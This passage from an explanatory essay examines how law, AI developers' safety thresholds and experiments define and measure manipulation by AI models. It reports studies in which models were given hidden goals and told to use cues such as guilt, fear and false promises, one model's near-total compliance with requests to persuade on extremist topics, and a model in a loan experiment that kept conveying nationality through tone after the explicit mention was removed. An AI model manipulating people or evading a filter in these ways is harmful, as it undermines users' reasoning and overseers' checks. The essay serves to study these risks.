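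His legal proposal doesn't depend heavily on the general definition. He recommends starting with particular practices that trick people out of their time or money, and he compares the worst of them to theft. Hidden fees are one example. Suppose a ticket website shows a booking fee only on the last page to one group of visitors, and at the start to a similar group of the same size. If 1,000 people in the first group buy a ticket and 700 in the second do, hiding the fee produced 300 extra sales. A regulator doesn't need this experiment to enforce a rule that sellers must show the full price first.

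Rules like this are easy to apply because legislators have already made the value judgment. A right based on the general definition would cover more tactics, but courts would have to decide what counts as trickery, and open pressure might not qualify.

### A dangerous level of capability

AI developers often set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether new models have reached them. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if its "manipulative capabilities" let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if these changes are reasonably likely to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

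Apart from the word "manipulative", this definition covers only the size of an effect and the harm that follows. It doesn't explain why a model that changed millions of people's minds through sound arguments would not be manipulating them. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) described the new category as one for persuasiveness.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 610 people in the UK. Some talked about an issue with a chatbot, which was told to win them over and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Researchers then measured changes in opinion and asked participants whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures,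 but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it didn't reach the threshold. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

The report separates process harm, which comes from interfering with someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, such as losing money. The threshold concerns outcomes; in the earlier terms, it depends mostly on how much Y changes and whether anyone suffers, rather than on how the influence reaches Y.

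### Counting manipulative cues

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both process and outcome in a larger set of studies at Google DeepMind. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. They cite Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Noggle in support, although these philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden and whether it must introduce a mistake.

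To make the definition measurable, the researchers replaced it with eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning other groups;
- making people doubt their surroundings;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- a false sense of urgency or scarcity.

A second language model checked Gemini 3 Pro's replies for these cues. The researchers had compared the second model's judgments with human ratings of 499 replies.

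The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read one-sided cards. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. The rest talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use manipulative cues and told it not to deceive anyone.

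In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had no such instructions. The difference in outcomes was much smaller.

| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | both models did better on three of four measures | no significant difference |
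| Investment | both models did better on three of four measures | strengthened more people's existing beliefs, with no other significant difference |
| Food supplements | the instructed model reversed more beliefs; the other model strengthened fewer | reversed more beliefs |

The last column is a better estimate of the effect of manipulation than the middle one. Both models argue for a position, so comparing either with the cards mixes the effect of manipulation with that of ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Even the last column doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, since a model that uses a paragraph to appeal to guilt may have less room for facts.

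They also found that people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned others. These are correlations, because the researchers did not control when the model used each cue. The model may have appealed to fear more often when participants resisted its other arguments. Their resistance would then explain both the appeal and the unchanged belief, and the correlation would not show whether the appeal had any effect. To find out, researchers would have to randomize when the model appeals to fear.

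Other tests look at what a model argues for, not how it argues. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Refusing to promote extremism is important, but a model that always refuses could still manipulate people on ordinary subjects, for example by making them feel guilty for not buying insurance.

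### What a measured effect leaves open

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion measure its effects without claiming to measure manipulation, so they help test how much one can learn from effects alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

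In one experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, some to Claude Opus 4.6, and some to an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. In the other experiments, AI models changed opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did.

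Because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random, they can be confident that the conversations caused these differences. What they estimated is a total effect,

E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(unrelated conversation)],

where Y is the donation or opinion. The total effect adds up every path from the conversation to Y. Suppose one chatbot raises donations by 21 pence by describing accurately what the charity does, and another raises them by 21 pence with stories about children who don't exist. They have the same total effect, but only the second deceives anyone.

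To investigate how the AI models changed people's opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to messages as short as the debaters' own, sent at the same slow pace. This cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and removed the models' advantage over debaters who had trained against them. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted changes in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

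Several explanations fit these results. Each extra claim may give people another reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without assessing them. The first two explanations resemble rational persuasion, and the third resembles manipulation as bypassing theories describe it. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

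The follow-up offers a small clue, because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI models' effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. But both faded. Five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation.

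A further experiment could measure how much the effect depends on false beliefs by correcting the AI's false claims for a random half of the participants before they decide whether to donate. If the correction reduced the average donation by 6 pence, false beliefs would probably account for a good part of the original 21-pence effect. The estimate wouldn't be exact, because a correction might also make people doubt the true claims. It also wouldn't cover excessive guilt, because a fact-checker can't correct that without deciding how much guilt is fitting.

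### Three difficult cases

Three invented cases show where these definitions are likely to go wrong:

- **A true but frightening message.** A chatbot accurately describes the effects of lung cancer to a smoker, who is frightened and quits. Few people would call this manipulation.
- **Persistent nagging.** An app asks a user every evening to buy a more expensive plan. He knows exactly what it costs and thinks he shouldn't buy it, but he eventually gives in.
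- **Content selected only for its effect.** The burglar alarm company's program sends householders the staged photograph because it sells the most alarms. Theories of intent and of indifference disagree about this case, but most of the customers would probably feel manipulated.

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition. The last row shows what would happen if someone treated a measured effect as a test of manipulation.

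| Working definition | Frightening message | Nagging | Selected photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | allowed | probably allowed | banned only if the technique is deceptive or manipulative and does significant harm |
| Sunstein's right | allowed if it helps the smoker reflect | allowed, unless it involves trickery | forbidden if the photograph tricks people |
| DeepMind's threshold | not reached | not reached | not reached without severe harm |
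| Eight cues | counted, if the judge treats it as an appeal to fear | missed, unless a cue such as guilt appears | counted as an appeal to fear |
| Measured effect | counted | counted once he gives in | counted |

The European ban and DeepMind's threshold mainly risk false negatives. This is partly deliberate, since legislators and developers may want to reserve their strongest measures for serious harm. It becomes a problem only if people conclude that anything below the threshold isn't manipulation. Nagging would escape the ban even if it did more harm, because the user has complete information but loses his resolve. To cover nagging, a court would have to read "ability to make an informed decision" to include the ability to act on that decision.

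Counting cues can wrongly flag an honest warning because it is frightening, and can miss manipulation by repetition because there is no category for it. The judge could assess a frightening warning about smoking better if it also had information about how dangerous smoking is and how frightened the smoker already was. But it would then be applying a standard for how much fear is fitting, not just recognising a cue.

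Identifying manipulation by its measured effects produces the most false positives, because it counts all successful persuasion as manipulation. It also misses manipulation that fails. If the app's user never gives in, the nagging has no effect on his choice, though he may reasonably object to it.

The selected photograph shows a different problem with counting cues. Suppose the company removes every message containing one of the eight cues and lets its program choose among the rest. The program will still pick whatever sells best, which may be a tactic that nobody has listed. The language model in the loan experiment did something similar when it stopped mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone. A regulator could catch this by examining how the program chooses as well as what it sends.
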